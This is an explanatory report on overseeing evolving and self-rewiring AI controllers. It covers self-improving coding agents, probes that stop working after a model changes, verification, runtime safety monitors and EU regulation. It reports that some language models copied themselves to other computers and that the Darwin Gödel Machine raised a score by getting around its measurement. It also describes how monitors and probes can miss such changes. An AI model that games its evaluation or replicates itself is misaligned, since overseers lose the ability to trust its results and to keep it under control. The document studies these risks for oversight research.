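*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) adds that breeders will have to judge complex systems by their behavior, which makes rare failures hard to find. For example, if a robot does something dangerous in one run out of 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that it will not appear in 1,000 test runs. The reply also cites experiments in which language models copied themselves to other computers, but acknowledges that this ability did not come from evolution. Both sides want to prevent uncontrolled reproduction, and they disagree mainly about how close current systems are to it.

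For structural mutation, the breeder's reply is strongest when evolution changes offspring in a closed simulator, because the engineer can stop the run without any robot's cooperation and a bad mutant harms nobody. But control of reproduction doesn't guarantee a good result. Sims controlled every part of his experiment and still bred creatures that fell over instead of walking. Boudry and Friederich themselves warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since people can breed aggressive dogs or build weapons. Their argument gives a reason to think selfish traits are less likely to evolve blindly, but it doesn't show that the breeder has chosen the right score.

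The reply also assumes that people really do control reproduction, and automation weakens this control. odNEAT, for example, has no central program that an operator could use to hold back a particular offspring. People wrote the energy score, so this is still breeding in one sense, but they make none of the individual decisions. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose assessing five properties:

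- whether the system can create new copies or instances of itself
- whether changes persist and pass to later versions
- whether it has a way to produce variation
- what selection pressures act on it
- what access it has to its environment

odNEAT has all five to some degree, yet its robots can't build more robots or leave their task. A useful threshold would therefore have to measure how far each property goes, and not just whether it is present.

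Stopping the evolution program is also a weaker safeguard once networks change during use. If a robot's network changes while the robot crosses a room, switching off the program prevents further changes but leaves the current network driving the wheels. Engineers need a separate way to stop the robot.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The closest recent test of these arguments in a more capable system involves evolving program code instead of neurons. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) evolved coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write and edit software. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical agent that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a test on coding problems. The language model's weights stay frozen, and the system changes only the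 code around it, such as the agent's tools and the order of its steps.

The system starts with one agent and repeats the following steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive, favoring agents that score well and have few offspring.
2. The parent examines records of its own test results and proposes an improvement.
3. The parent writes the improvement into a copy of its code.
4. The system tests the new agent, and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

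This is the coding equivalent of offspring mutation because the parent stays unchanged in the archive, but the parent designs the change instead of drawing it at random.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tested problems from SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Two simpler versions of the system did worse, one in which the first agent made all the modifications and one that kept only the latest working agent instead of an archive.

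The improvements carried over to another benchmark and a newer language model. The best agent from the SWE-bench run also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which it had not encountered during evolution. With the newer model, it solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench problems, compared with 19.0% for the original agent using the same model.

Boudry considers the system a form of breeding because people chose the benchmarks that largely determine which agents reproduce. The design supports this view, since the agents can't modify the archive or the procedure that picks parents. They run in isolated environments with strict time limits, and the archive records each lineage. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful or malicious behavior.

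In an additional experiment on reducing false statements by the language model, Zhang and colleagues reported that the system raised its score by getting around the measurement instead of solving the problem. People had defined the score, controlled reproduction and could have stopped the run at any time. These powers let them contain and discard the result but did not prevent it. Zhang and colleagues also warn that if a benchmark leaves out properties such as safety, repeated self-improvement could amplify the resulting faults over many generations.

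Other coding agents lack some of the limits that make this system resemble breeding. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. A third, Live-SWE-agent, changes its own tools while it works on a task, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). An inspection before the run would miss those changes.

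## Whether people can still understand a network that keeps changing

If a coding agent rewrites its own tools during a task, or a robot's network gains neurons while it drives, its overseers' understanding of it can go out of date. Overseers need to know what changed, what each part of the network now does, and whether their earlier findings still hold. A log can record the changes almost automatically. Working out what each part does takes research, even when the network stays the same. Outdated findings are the easiest problem to overlook, because there is no visible sign when a finding stops being true.

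### How a probe goes wrong

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a network's internal signals as input. To train one, an engineer records the signals in many situations, labels each situation, and fits a weight to each signal so that the weighted sum separates the two labels.

Suppose the foraging robot has a heat sensor and a hidden neuron, A, that slows both wheels when a person is near. A produces about 0.8 near a person and 0.1 otherwise. The engineer trains the simplest possible probe, which reads only A and reports a person whenever the signal is above 0.45. Four structural changes could affect it as follows:

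| Change | A near a person | A with nobody near | Probe | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a neuron between the heat sensor and A | 0.7 | 0.1 | Still correct | Slows slightly less |
| Move the heat connection from A to a new neuron that also slows the wheels | 0.1 | 0.1 | Misses every person | Slows as before |
| Connect a light sensor to A | 0.9 | 0.7 in a bright room | False alarms in bright rooms | Also slows in bright rooms |
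| Remove A's connections to the wheels | 0.8 | 0.1 | Still correct | No longer slows |

Moving the heat connection breaks the probe without changing how the robot drives, so a driving test would not reveal the fault. Removing A's connections to the wheels leaves the probe accurate, but the robot no longer slows down for the people it detects. Software can also attach a probe to the wrong neuron, which could easily happen in a system like Cortex that renumbers neurons after a deletion.

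Retraining the probe would fix the missed detections, but it takes time. If the engineer needs 300 labeled examples and the robot completes ten cycles a second, collecting them takes at least 30 seconds, and some of the examples must include people near the robot. If the network rewires itself every few seconds, the new probe will be out of date before it is ready. Retraining also can't repair the missing link between A and the wheels.

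### Probes after further training

The best evidence on how long probes keep working comes from language models, whose weights change in further training while their topology stays the same. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four models to tell unsafe requests, such as how to kill a person, from safe ones that use the same alarming words, such as how to kill a computer process. Tsatsos then applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its model. One was the developer's chat version, and the other was trained on the output of a stronger reasoning model.

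The direction that separates safe from unsafe requests in the space of internal signals had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes still worked about as well as before. The chance that they scored a random unsafe request higher than a random safe one changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. A 35-degree turn alone would leave a fixed probe with cos 35°, or about 82%, of the separation between the two groups. In the successors trained on a stronger model's output, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation.

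The probes that survived retraining kept their original faults. On a separate set of requests, they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless ones that sounded harmful.

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on eight chat models, then applied them unchanged to 138 versions of those models further trained on harmless data. In 84 of these versions, the share of harmful requests that the model answered had risen by at least ten percentage points.

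The result depended on where in the text the probe read the model's signals. At the end of the user's request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests as well as before in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests. The difference was still present in the models' signals but had less effect on their answers, as in the robot whose neuron A has lost its connections to the wheels. At the last marker before the answer begins, the probes missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the versions that refused less. The more a version's compliance had risen, the less separation remained there, with a rank correlation of −0.87.

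An overseer could therefore use one probe to check whether the network still represents a danger, and a second, closer to the output, to check whether that information still affects its behavior. The second probe can't prove that it does, because Cao and colleagues measured only what the signals contain, not whether the model uses it. *Represented but misread* (2026) found a similar pattern for information about who wrote a text. Probes from before the later training still worked on signals from the text itself, but transferred only partly to the point where the model forms its answer.

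Mutation changes weights at random, and random damage may be harder to measure with a probe than the changes made by training. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) tested probes that predict how well a model will do on benchmarks. A probe from training step 200,000 was just as accurate at step 800,000. But when the researchers added strong random noise to every weight, the model's score fell from 0.498 to 0.292, while the predicted score fell less than a third as much, from 0.516 to 0.456.

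None of these models gained or lost a neuron. The closest evidence on changed structure is *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), which moved probes from a model with 70 million parameters to one with 160 million by learning a translation between their signals. The probes worked reasonably well on most of the eight datasets, but the ones for programming code and language worked only after the researchers retrained them. The larger model had not grown out of the smaller one, so this result only suggests what might happen to a probe when a single network grows.

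### Cannell's prediction and Pope's reply

In a 2021 post, *DL towards the unaligned Recursive Self-Optimization attractor* (DL stands for deep learning), Jacob Cannell argued that attempts to understand self-changing systems would fail. Computer vision researchers used to design by hand the features a program looked for, until networks that learned their own features replaced those designs. Researchers then built increasingly elaborate network layouts, until the transformer, a simpler and more general layout, displaced many of them. Each time, automatic optimization took over work that people had been doing.

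People still design the architecture and the learning algorithm. Cannell predicted that optimization would take over both during the 2020s and eventually produce systems that reconfigure themselves as their data and computing power change. He drew two main conclusions for oversight:

- **Interpretability will fail.** Interpretability is the study of what a network's internal parts do. Cannell expects future systems to be more opaque than present ones.
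- **Constraints built into the architecture will fail,** because the system will replace the architecture. For example, an engineer might leave out any path from the robot's camera to its gripper, but a network that rewires itself could add one.

Cannell also expected that teaching a system human values would become much harder, that progress would be faster than exponential, and that political agreement on limits would probably fail. In Cannell's worst case, people would control only the system's initial objective, computing power and training data. Cannell cited AlphaGo Zero as a precedent, because it learned Go from scratch and played much better than the predecessor that had beaten a human champion.

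Quintin Pope replied in the comments that self-optimizing systems might be easier to interpret than current ones. Many current networks pass everything through a single stack of layers, which mixes different kinds of computation. The brain has separate regions for vision, hearing and other functions, and Pope expected a system that could route information freely to develop similarly specialized parts. Researchers also understand a surprising amount about the brain without having designed it or knowing its learning algorithm. Most interpretability methods look for patterns in internal signals, so Pope thought they could be adapted to a system with an unfamiliar design.

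Pope's second argument was that the parts of a network need a shared format to communicate. For example, a part that detects trees must be able to use signals from a part that detects leaves. The network must also turn its internal signals into output that people can read. Pope therefore expected that the output stage could translate signals from earlier parts too. Researchers had already done this with language models by applying the final step, which turns signals into words, to the middle layers. Pope also doubted that architectures would change very fast, because brain layout varies so little between species that a specialist in human brains can readily study squirrels.

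Cannell accepted that specialization would help, but argued that the brain specializes because short wiring saves space and energy, which matters much less when an ordinary computer simulates a network. Readable output also doesn't guarantee that people can understand the system that produced it. A computer from the 1950s and a modern one both produce readable output, but the modern one is far harder to understand. Cannell described the post as exploring a worst case, and said the main problem was the cost of analyzing a system that changes rapidly and may be spread across several organizations. The disagreement was then about how complex such systems become, how the cost of understanding them grows, and how much people will pay. Cannell thought that people would eventually have to delegate the work to AI systems they already trust.

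The strong version of Cannell's prediction has not yet come true, since leading language models keep a fixed topology while in use. The self-rewiring networks of Plantec and colleagues also mostly stabilize after a short early period, which fits Pope's expectation of slower change. But Pope's argument about shared formats depends on a training process that coordinates the parts, as gradient training does by adjusting them together. Random mutation doesn't coordinate them, and selection on a score doesn't reward tidiness, so a tangled controller that collects 20 pieces of food will leave more offspring than a tidy one that collects 19.

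### The same picture from two different networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, found that evolution can produce very tidy networks. They used networks from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents, and a version of NEAT mutated the networks that generated them to make the next 15. This is offspring mutation in which human choice replaces a fitness score.

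Each network draws one picture by calculating every pixel's color from the pixel's horizontal and vertical position and its distance from the center. Running the network on every pixel shows everything it can do. Researchers can also picture the signal of any hidden neuron in the same way to see how the network builds up the image.

Kumar and colleagues examined a network that draws a skull, along with two others that draw a butterfly and an apple. They converted the evolved skull network into an equivalent one with regular layers, gave a copy new random weights, and trained the copy by gradient methods to produce the same image. The two skulls looked identical, but the networks produced them differently:

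- **Evolved network:** Left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Separate neurons correspond to the skull's overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth. The whole network contains only 24 distinct patterns.
- **Trained network:** The hidden layers contain an irregular patchwork with many more patterns. The two sides become symmetrical only at the output.

Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, changing a single weight could open the mouth or make one eye wink, and most changes left a recognizable skull. In the trained network, changing any weight distorted the image in a meaningless way. They call the trained network's organization fractured, because it handles one concept in several disconnected pieces, and entangled, because features that should be independent affect each other. The difference between the networks remained when they used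 a standard activation function and when they looked at combinations of neurons instead of single ones.

If a robot's controller were as well organized as the evolved skull, a mutation might change its speed without affecting its steering, and an overseer could say what many of the weights do. But NEAT does not guarantee such organization. In an earlier experiment that Kumar and colleagues cite, NEAT had to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets, without people choosing, and the resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the originals. The visitors' open-ended choices may therefore matter more than structural mutation. People tend to like symmetry, and they could keep a symmetrical shape long before it became a skull. Evolving a robot to collect as much food as possible is more like the fixed-target experiment than like Picbreeder.

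Agents are also harder to inspect. The original foraging robot has two smell sensors and no loops, so a researcher could plot each neuron's signal for every pair of readings. Adding a looped neuron would make the signal depend on past readings too. Adding a color sensor with five readings would require a seven-dimensional plot, even without accounting for memory. The robot's actions also affect what it senses next, which a plot of a single neuron doesn't show.

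Later work has tested what produces tidy networks, but only in networks that stay fixed after training. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept an evolved network's wiring, reset most of its weights and trained it by gradient methods. The result was partly organized, with many symmetrical patterns. Removing duplicate neurons from a trained network cut it from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its structure clearer. They scored such networks by changing each weight slightly and having an AI vision model judge whether the picture still showed the same object. Networks cut to the same size by three standard ways of removing weights scored zero, so small size is not enough to make a network readable. Each picture also had a best number of layers, and networks with more or fewer did worse. They trained a separate network at each depth,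 so this does not show what happens when a finished network gains a layer.

Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, reran Picbreeder with AI models choosing the pictures. The human archive was more varied and had sharper images. The researchers did not try to reproduce the quality of the networks' internal organization, so it remains unclear whether that quality depends on human taste.

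In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) tried to get tidy networks from gradient training. Their method is close to one Pope suggested in the exchange with Cannell, which was to train a large network so that smaller ones could easily learn to imitate it. Sheppard and colleagues add a second network that has to compress the first one's signals into a few numbers and reconstruct them. They train the first network both to do its task and to make this reconstruction easy. Two of the researchers also worked on the skull study.

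On the butterfly picture, the method could produce more regular and symmetrical neurons than ordinary training, although the results varied with the random starting weights. In a second test, a small language-model-style network learned a form of division from half of the possible problems. With the best version of the method, the network could solve the other half after a median of 8,000 training steps, compared with 98,000 without the method. This is a small counterexample to Cannell's argument that making a network readable would make it less capable. But people may not be able to understand signals that another network can compress, and Sheppard and colleagues have not tried the method on large models or on agents.

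The evidence on large models is mixed. Sheppard and colleagues cite work that found orderly internal patterns for counting, colors and days of the week. But they also cite a test in which GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well after changes to the prompt that did not affect its meaning. Nick Cammarata's *Neural networks are already clean* (2026), which they cite as well, suggests networks are easier to understand than researchers had thought.

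### What mutation records can tell an overseer

Picbreeder also shows how useful an evolutionary record can be. According to Earle and colleagues, a dataset of 9,758 published images survives with their complete ancestry. Kumar and colleagues used the skull's ancestry to find that its symmetry arose between iterations 20 and 36, well before the picture resembled a face or a skull. The final network alone could not have shown when the symmetry arose.

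The record was informative because researchers could rebuild each ancestor and see its entire behavior in one picture. They would have learned much less from a list of edits without the networks, because the effect of an edit such as DXNN's splice depends on the weights and sometimes on later edits. A new neuron may do nothing until a later mutation connects it to the gripper, and neither entry would look alarming by itself.

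A record does make it possible to return to an earlier version, provided it includes the weights and, for a live network, the values in its loops. Whatever the law requires, a useful log of live mutation would contain at least:

- **The edit:** the time, the operator, and permanent identifiers for the neurons and connections involved, which the system never reuses.
- **The full state before and after:** topology, weights, activation functions, learning rules, values in loops and the version of the software.
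- **The cause:** the person, timer, growth rule or network output that triggered the edit, with the signals, rewards and random numbers behind it.
- **The circumstances:** sensor readings and motor commands for some time before and after the edit.
- **The measured effect:** how far the outputs changed on a fixed set of recorded inputs, both immediately and after further learning.
- **Affected findings:** the probes and tests that relied on the altered parts, and whether anyone has repeated them.
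- **Decisions:** who or what approved the edit, and any requests the system refused or changes it reversed.

The log also has to be somewhere the network can't write to, like the exoself's backups.

Storage is not a serious obstacle for small networks. At four bytes per weight, a network with 4,096 connections takes up about 16 kilobytes, so saving all its weights ten times a second would produce about 14 gigabytes a day. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 gigabytes at two bytes each, so its log would have to consist mostly of changes since the last save, with only an occasional full copy.

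With such a log, an engineer could restore the network to its state just before an edit and run it on the recorded sensor readings, once with the edit and once without. The first difference between the two sets of motor commands would show when the edit began to affect the robot's behavior. After that point the comparison becomes less reliable, because a robot that had moved differently would have sensed different things. The engineer would need a simulator to estimate what those were.

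Reading the log is harder than storing it, because a self-rewiring network can produce far more entries than a person could review. A program could filter them, for example by showing only the edits that changed the outputs by more than a set amount. But that filter would hide a new neuron that has no effect when it is added and could affect the outputs later, so the program would also have to recheck earlier edits whenever a new edit connects to the parts they changed.

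## Verifying and approving a controller that keeps changing

Engineers can use a mutation log to explain a change only after the robot has started driving with it, but a formal proof can rule out some kinds of behavior beforehand. A verifier is a program that proves, by calculation instead of test runs, that a network's output stays within chosen limits for every input in a chosen range. Each proof applies to only one network, so an engineer who adds a neuron usually has to prove the result again.

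### What a proof covers

Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, write the property to prove as

∀x ∈ D_in : f(x) ∈ D_out

Here f is the network, D_in is the set of inputs to check, D_out is the set of safe outputs, and ∀ means "for every".

The foraging robot's original network is simple enough to verify by hand. Its right wheel's output is tanh(1.0 × left smell + 0.5 × right smell). Suppose both sensors read between 0 and 1, and the engineer wants the output to stay between 0 and 0.95, because a negative output would run the wheel backwards. The sum can't be less than 0 or more than 1.5, and tanh always rises with its input, so the output lies between 0 and about 0.905. This holds for every possible pair of readings, including any that a test run would miss.

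NEAT's operators might insert the looped neuron between the left sensor and the right wheel. The wheel's sum would then be h + 0.5 × right smell, where h is the new neuron's output, and the old calculation doesn't cover h. If the loop's weight is positive and h starts at zero, h can't become negative or reach 1, so the wheel stays within its limits. But if the loop's weight is −2, a strong smell on the left raises h to 0.76, and when the smell vanishes, h drops to tanh(−2 × 0.76) = −0.91. If there is no smell on the right either, the wheel runs backwards at 72% of full speed. A proof therefore has to cover the new weights as well as the new topology.

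After a function-preserving change, the proof remains valid until learning alters the new weights. The engineer can calculate how much those weights may change without invalidating it. The wheel's sum can rise from 1.5 to 1.83 before the output reaches 0.95, so a new neuron whose output always lies between 0 and 1 can feed the wheel through any weight from 0 to 0.33. This holds whatever feeds the new neuron, even a sensor added after the engineer wrote the proof. A supervising program could enforce the limit on a live robot with one comparison per cycle.

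Limiting the wheels' outputs isn't enough to rule out collisions, since the robot can hit a wall at any permitted speed. The verifier also needs a model of the robot's body and surroundings, and has to follow the sense-think-act cycle through many steps. *NNV* (Johnson, 2020) describes a tool that does this for networks without loops. If the model of the body is linear and the network uses functions such as ReLU, the tool can calculate exactly which states the system can reach. For nonlinear models, it calculates a larger region that is certain to contain those states, so it may fail to prove that a safe system is safe. The two case studies were an adaptive cruise control and the ACAS Xu networks, which are used to help drones avoid other aircraft. The robot's looped neuron would need a different method.

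### Reusing an old proof

Verification gets slower as networks grow. Each ReLU neuron is either on or off, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ on/off combinations. Verifiers avoid most of this work by first calculating rough limits on the neurons' values, then splitting a neuron into its two cases only where those limits are too loose to show whether the property holds.

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) describes IVAN, a method that saves the record of these splits, drops the ones that helped little, and starts from the rest when the network changes. In the paper's worked example, the updated network needs three calculations of limits instead of nine. In tests on networks with 300 to 9,508 neurons, IVAN was on average 2.4 times as fast as verifying from scratch for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for ACAS Xu networks. In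 the best case, verification time fell from 75.54 seconds to 1.73, a 43-fold speed-up.

The method saved less time when the network changed more. In these tests, the networks were updated by storing each weight less precisely. The overall speed-up on the image classifiers was 1.9 to 4.4 times with 16-bit weights, but only 1.3 to 2.0 times with coarser 8-bit weights. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports the same difficulty with a related method. When a change alters a network's behavior substantially, much of the old proof is useless and the search may even take longer.

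Cheng and Yan instead save, for each layer, a region that contains every signal the layer can produce. After fine-tuning, the verifier checks that each altered layer still maps the region before it into the region after it. These checks are small and can run in parallel. For a one-tenth-scale model car that steered from camera images, proving the property again took as little as 0.16% of the original time.

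Engineers can also reuse a proof when the range of inputs grows, such as when a robot reaches new places. Suppose a network's output can change at most 100 times as fast as its input, and every new input is within 0.02 of an old one. The output can then move by at most 2. If it used to lie between 1 and 8, it now lies between −1 and 10, which is still within a limit of ±10, so the engineer doesn't have to examine the network again.

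Neither method covers new neurons as published. IVAN's saved splits refer to a fixed set of neurons, and Cheng and Yan consider only changed weights. But a new connection between neighboring layers is equivalent to a weight that rises from zero, so both could in principle handle it. There are also two plausible ways to extend them to new neurons, although neither team tested them:

- **Skip the altered layer.** If layer 3 gains a neuron, its saved region no longer fits, but the regions for layers 2 and 4 still do. The verifier can check layers 3 and 4 together, and if signals from layer 2's region still end up in layer 4's, the rest of the old proof holds.
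- **Reserve spare neurons.** The engineer can verify a larger network from the start, with unused neurons whose weights are all zero. Growth inside that fixed maximum, as in *Neuroplastic Expansion*, then only changes weights.

Newer work hasn't filled this gap. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, from March 2026, reuses earlier results when an engineer asks a new question about a fixed network. That would help when a robot's safety limits change, but not when its network grows.

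Even with the best speed-ups, verification is too slow for changes that take effect without warning. IVAN's 1.73 seconds on a 64-core computer is long enough for a robot that senses and acts ten times a second to complete 17 cycles. A verifier can still approve offspring before they run, or approve a proposed change to a running network while the old version stays in control. But if a growth rule rewires the network at every step, as in Plantec's agents, no verifier of this kind can keep up, and the engineer would instead have to prove the property for every network the rule could produce.

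### A growing network on board an F-15

NASA flight-tested a growing neural network in 2003. The Intelligent Flight Control System project aimed to develop a controller that could keep a damaged aircraft flying, for example after a control surface had jammed. The test aircraft was a heavily modified F-15B with extra control surfaces ahead of the wings. *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* (Williams-Hayes, 2004) reports some of the results.

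No neural network in this system moved the control surfaces directly. A conventional controller did that, using numbers called stability and control derivatives, which describe how strongly the aircraft responds to a given change. One of them, for instance, is how hard the nose pitches up or down when the wing meets the air at a steeper angle. A pretrained network supplied these numbers for each flight condition, and its weights stayed fixed in flight. The first-generation system then added two parts:

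1. A parameter identification program estimated the derivatives from the aircraft's motion, and passed on the difference between its estimates and the pretrained network's values.
2. A Dynamic Cell Structure (DCS) network learned these differences, so that it could recall the right correction when the aircraft returned to a similar flight condition.

A DCS network is a kind of adjustable map in which each node represents a region of possible inputs, such as a combination of speed, altitude and angle of attack, and edges link neighboring regions. Learning moves the nodes towards the inputs that occur and strengthens or weakens the edges. The network can also add nodes and edges. In the original method, which Jörg Bruske and Gerald Sommer published in 1995, the network adds a node beside the one with the most accumulated error, so the map becomes finer where it has been least accurate. This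 is self-triggered mutation by a fixed growth rule. NASA's engineers split the DCS into five separate networks to make it faster and more accurate. Williams-Hayes does not report how many nodes these networks gained in flight.

Engineers had trained the fixed network on data for square engine nozzles, but the aircraft flew with round ones. They discovered this only after the 1999 flights, in which the aircraft had handled poorly in pitch. When the project restarted in 2001, they deliberately left the network uncorrected to test whether the learning parts would detect the error.

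During a 15-second automated maneuver at 20,000 feet, the parameter identification program produced its first valid estimate after about four seconds. The DCS then began to move away from the faulty values, changing more smoothly than the estimates it followed. One derivative differed from its pretrained value by more than 50%. Two of the four estimated corrections were nearly the same across two such maneuvers, but the other two differed by a factor of about two.

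In these flights the DCS ran open loop, meaning that its outputs went to a recorder and the control room but did not affect the aircraft. To find out whether corrections would have helped, the engineers tested them in a simulator, using averages of the parameter identification program's estimates rather than the DCS's outputs. The predicted handling rose from Level 2 to Level 1, the best category, and the average score on a standard pilot rating scale improved by more than two points. This improvement supports the estimates but provides little evidence about the network that grew.

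| What NASA tested | Did the network's structure change? | Where | Did it affect control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained network | No | Flights in 1999 and 2002 | Yes |
| Parameter identification with DCS | Yes, by adding nodes and edges | Flights in summer 2003 | No |
| Averaged corrections from those flights | No growing network involved | Simulator | Yes, in simulation |
| Complete system with DCS | Yes | Piloted simulator | Yes, in simulation |
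| Later adaptive system | No, only its weights adapted | Flights | Yes |

The complete system also improved flying qualities in the piloted simulator. But for the later flights, NASA used a different kind of network, which adjusts the weights on a fixed set of combinations of its inputs. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* describes tests of this system in which engineers abruptly made the aircraft less stable. Those flights are evidence about learning in a live controller, but not about structural change.

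### Stability and confidence in the NASA system

An adaptive network could keep changing its corrections without ever settling, or settle on wrong ones. Yerramalla, Fuller and colleagues studied the first problem in *Lyapunov analysis of neural network stability in an adaptive flight control system* (2003). They used a Lyapunov function, a quantity like the energy of a ball rolling in a bowl. If it always falls while the system is away from its resting point, the system must come to rest there. They proved that the dynamic cell structure (DCS) network settles in this sense while it learns from a fixed set of data. For data that keep changing, they proposed a monitor to detect instability during operation.

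The condition matters because damage in flight changes the data suddenly, just when the aircraft most needs the network. The proof also covers only the network's learning, not the aircraft, so it doesn't rule out a network that settles on the wrong correction or reaches the right one too late.

NASA's engineers also had the parameter identification program check each estimate before the DCS learned from it. The program checked the estimate's statistical uncertainty, whether the maneuver had provided enough information, and whether the estimate persisted. It flagged each estimate as valid or invalid, and the DCS ignored the invalid ones. As another safeguard, the engineers cut the number of estimated derivatives from 26 to 13, because pilots tend to move several control surfaces together, which makes the surfaces' effects hard to tell apart.

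After the networks produced their values, a safety monitor compared sums of related derivatives with stored limits. One large error, or a smaller one that lasted for several time steps, made the system fall back to a simpler mode. The monitor could catch an absurd value, but not necessarily a wrong one that looked plausible. The nozzle mistake shows how much harm a plausible error can do. It came from a network that never changed in flight, so freezing a network may prevent new errors, but it does not remove existing ones.

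### A simple controller that can take over

Runtime assurance monitors the machine instead of the network's parameters. Engineers put a switch between the network and the motors, and a monitor repeatedly calculates whether the machine still has enough room to recover. If it doesn't, the switch gives control of the motors to a simple backup controller that the engineers have verified. Lui Sha and colleagues developed this arrangement, called Simplex, in the 1990s, and the standards body ASTM published a version for aircraft in 2017. The automatic ground collision avoidance system on US Air Force F-16s applies the same idea to human pilots, rolling the aircraft upright and pulling up if it is about to hit the ground.

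For the foraging robot, the backup controller could simply brake. Suppose the robot's motors limit it to 0.5 meters per second, its brakes slow it by 1 meter per second every second, and the monitor checks ten times a second. A person may walk towards it at 1.5 meters per second. The monitor has to allow for the following:

- **Robot, before the next check:** 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 meters
- **Robot, while braking:** 0.5² / (2 × 1) = 0.125 meters
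- **Person, during both:** 1.5 × (0.1 + 0.5) = 0.9 meters

The total is 1.075 meters, so if the monitor brakes whenever a person is within 1.1 meters, the robot will stop before they touch. This calculation doesn't depend on the network's neurons or weights, so unlike a proof about a particular network, it remains valid after offspring, live and self-triggered mutation. The monitor also acts earlier than DXNN's exoself, which restores old weights only after a run has scored badly.

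The guarantee holds only if everything else in the calculation stays the same. If someone fits faster motors, the robot needs more room. If the monitor's sensor misses a person in dark clothes, the robot won't brake. The monitor therefore needs its own sensors and, like the exoself's backups, must be inaccessible to the network.

A new actuator is a more serious problem. If the robot gains an arm that reaches 0.6 meters, it can touch a person while its wheels are still, and a monitor that controls only the wheels cannot stop the arm. The engineer has to extend the switch to the arm and add its reach to the safe distance. A closed device list helps, because the engineer can connect every listed actuator to the switch in advance. But for an actuator that sends messages or writes to a database, it is hard to define a safe distance or decide what the backup controller should do.

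The backup also has to work from whatever state the system is in when it takes over. A wheeled robot on a level floor can brake, but an aircraft has to keep flying. NASA wanted an adaptive network for damaged aircraft because a controller designed for an undamaged one may fail after damage. A simple backup could fail for the same reason, so runtime assurance may be weakest in the situations where adaptation is most useful.

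Finally, a network that learns may come to rely on the monitor. If the backup always brakes in time and the score counts only food, the robot loses little by driving straight at people. The monitor prevents collisions, but the robot still alarms people, and if the brakes fail, it hasn't learned to approach them cautiously. Engineers can reduce this reliance by subtracting points for each takeover and by pausing the network's learning while the backup is driving, since it would otherwise learn from movements it didn't command.

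### European rules on systems that keep learning

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 allows some systems to keep changing after sale if the provider has planned the changes. The Act places its main duties on high-risk systems, such as AI that performs a safety function in certain regulated products. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a documented check against the Act's requirements. A new assessment is required after a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

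Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, a change to a system that continues to learn after sale is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, the initial assessment covered it, and the technical documentation describes it. The wording does not distinguish between changes to weights and changes to topology, so the classification depends on how precisely the provider described the change.

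For a high-risk version of the foraging robot, a provider could state that the network may gain up to 20 neurons, with a cap on each new outgoing weight, and show that the robot remains safe throughout that range. Adding one neuron would then need no new assessment. If the documentation covered only weight changes, the neuron would be an unplanned change, and the provider would have to determine whether it affected compliance. A provider could plan for a new sensor in the same way, but it's much harder to assess in advance how a network will use a sensor it has never had. An unplanned color sensor would probably require a new assessment because the original accuracy and robustness tests didn't include color. A camera that lets the robot recognize individuals could also change the robot's purpose.

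A company that buys the robot and substantially modifies it by evolving it further counts as the provider under the Act, with all the provider's duties. High-risk systems must also record events automatically, including those that could help to identify a substantial modification. A log of structural changes would serve this purpose well, although the Act does not prescribe its format.

Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, most duties for high-risk systems apply from August 2026, and those for AI in already regulated products apply from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

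The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires an outside body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. People must be able to correct a machine with a self-evolving control system at all times, and the control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. The easiest way to keep a robot that adds a neuron within those limits is probably a fixed monitor outside the network. Adding an arm extends the robot's movement space, though adding a sensor doesn't by itself.

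### Planned changes to medical devices

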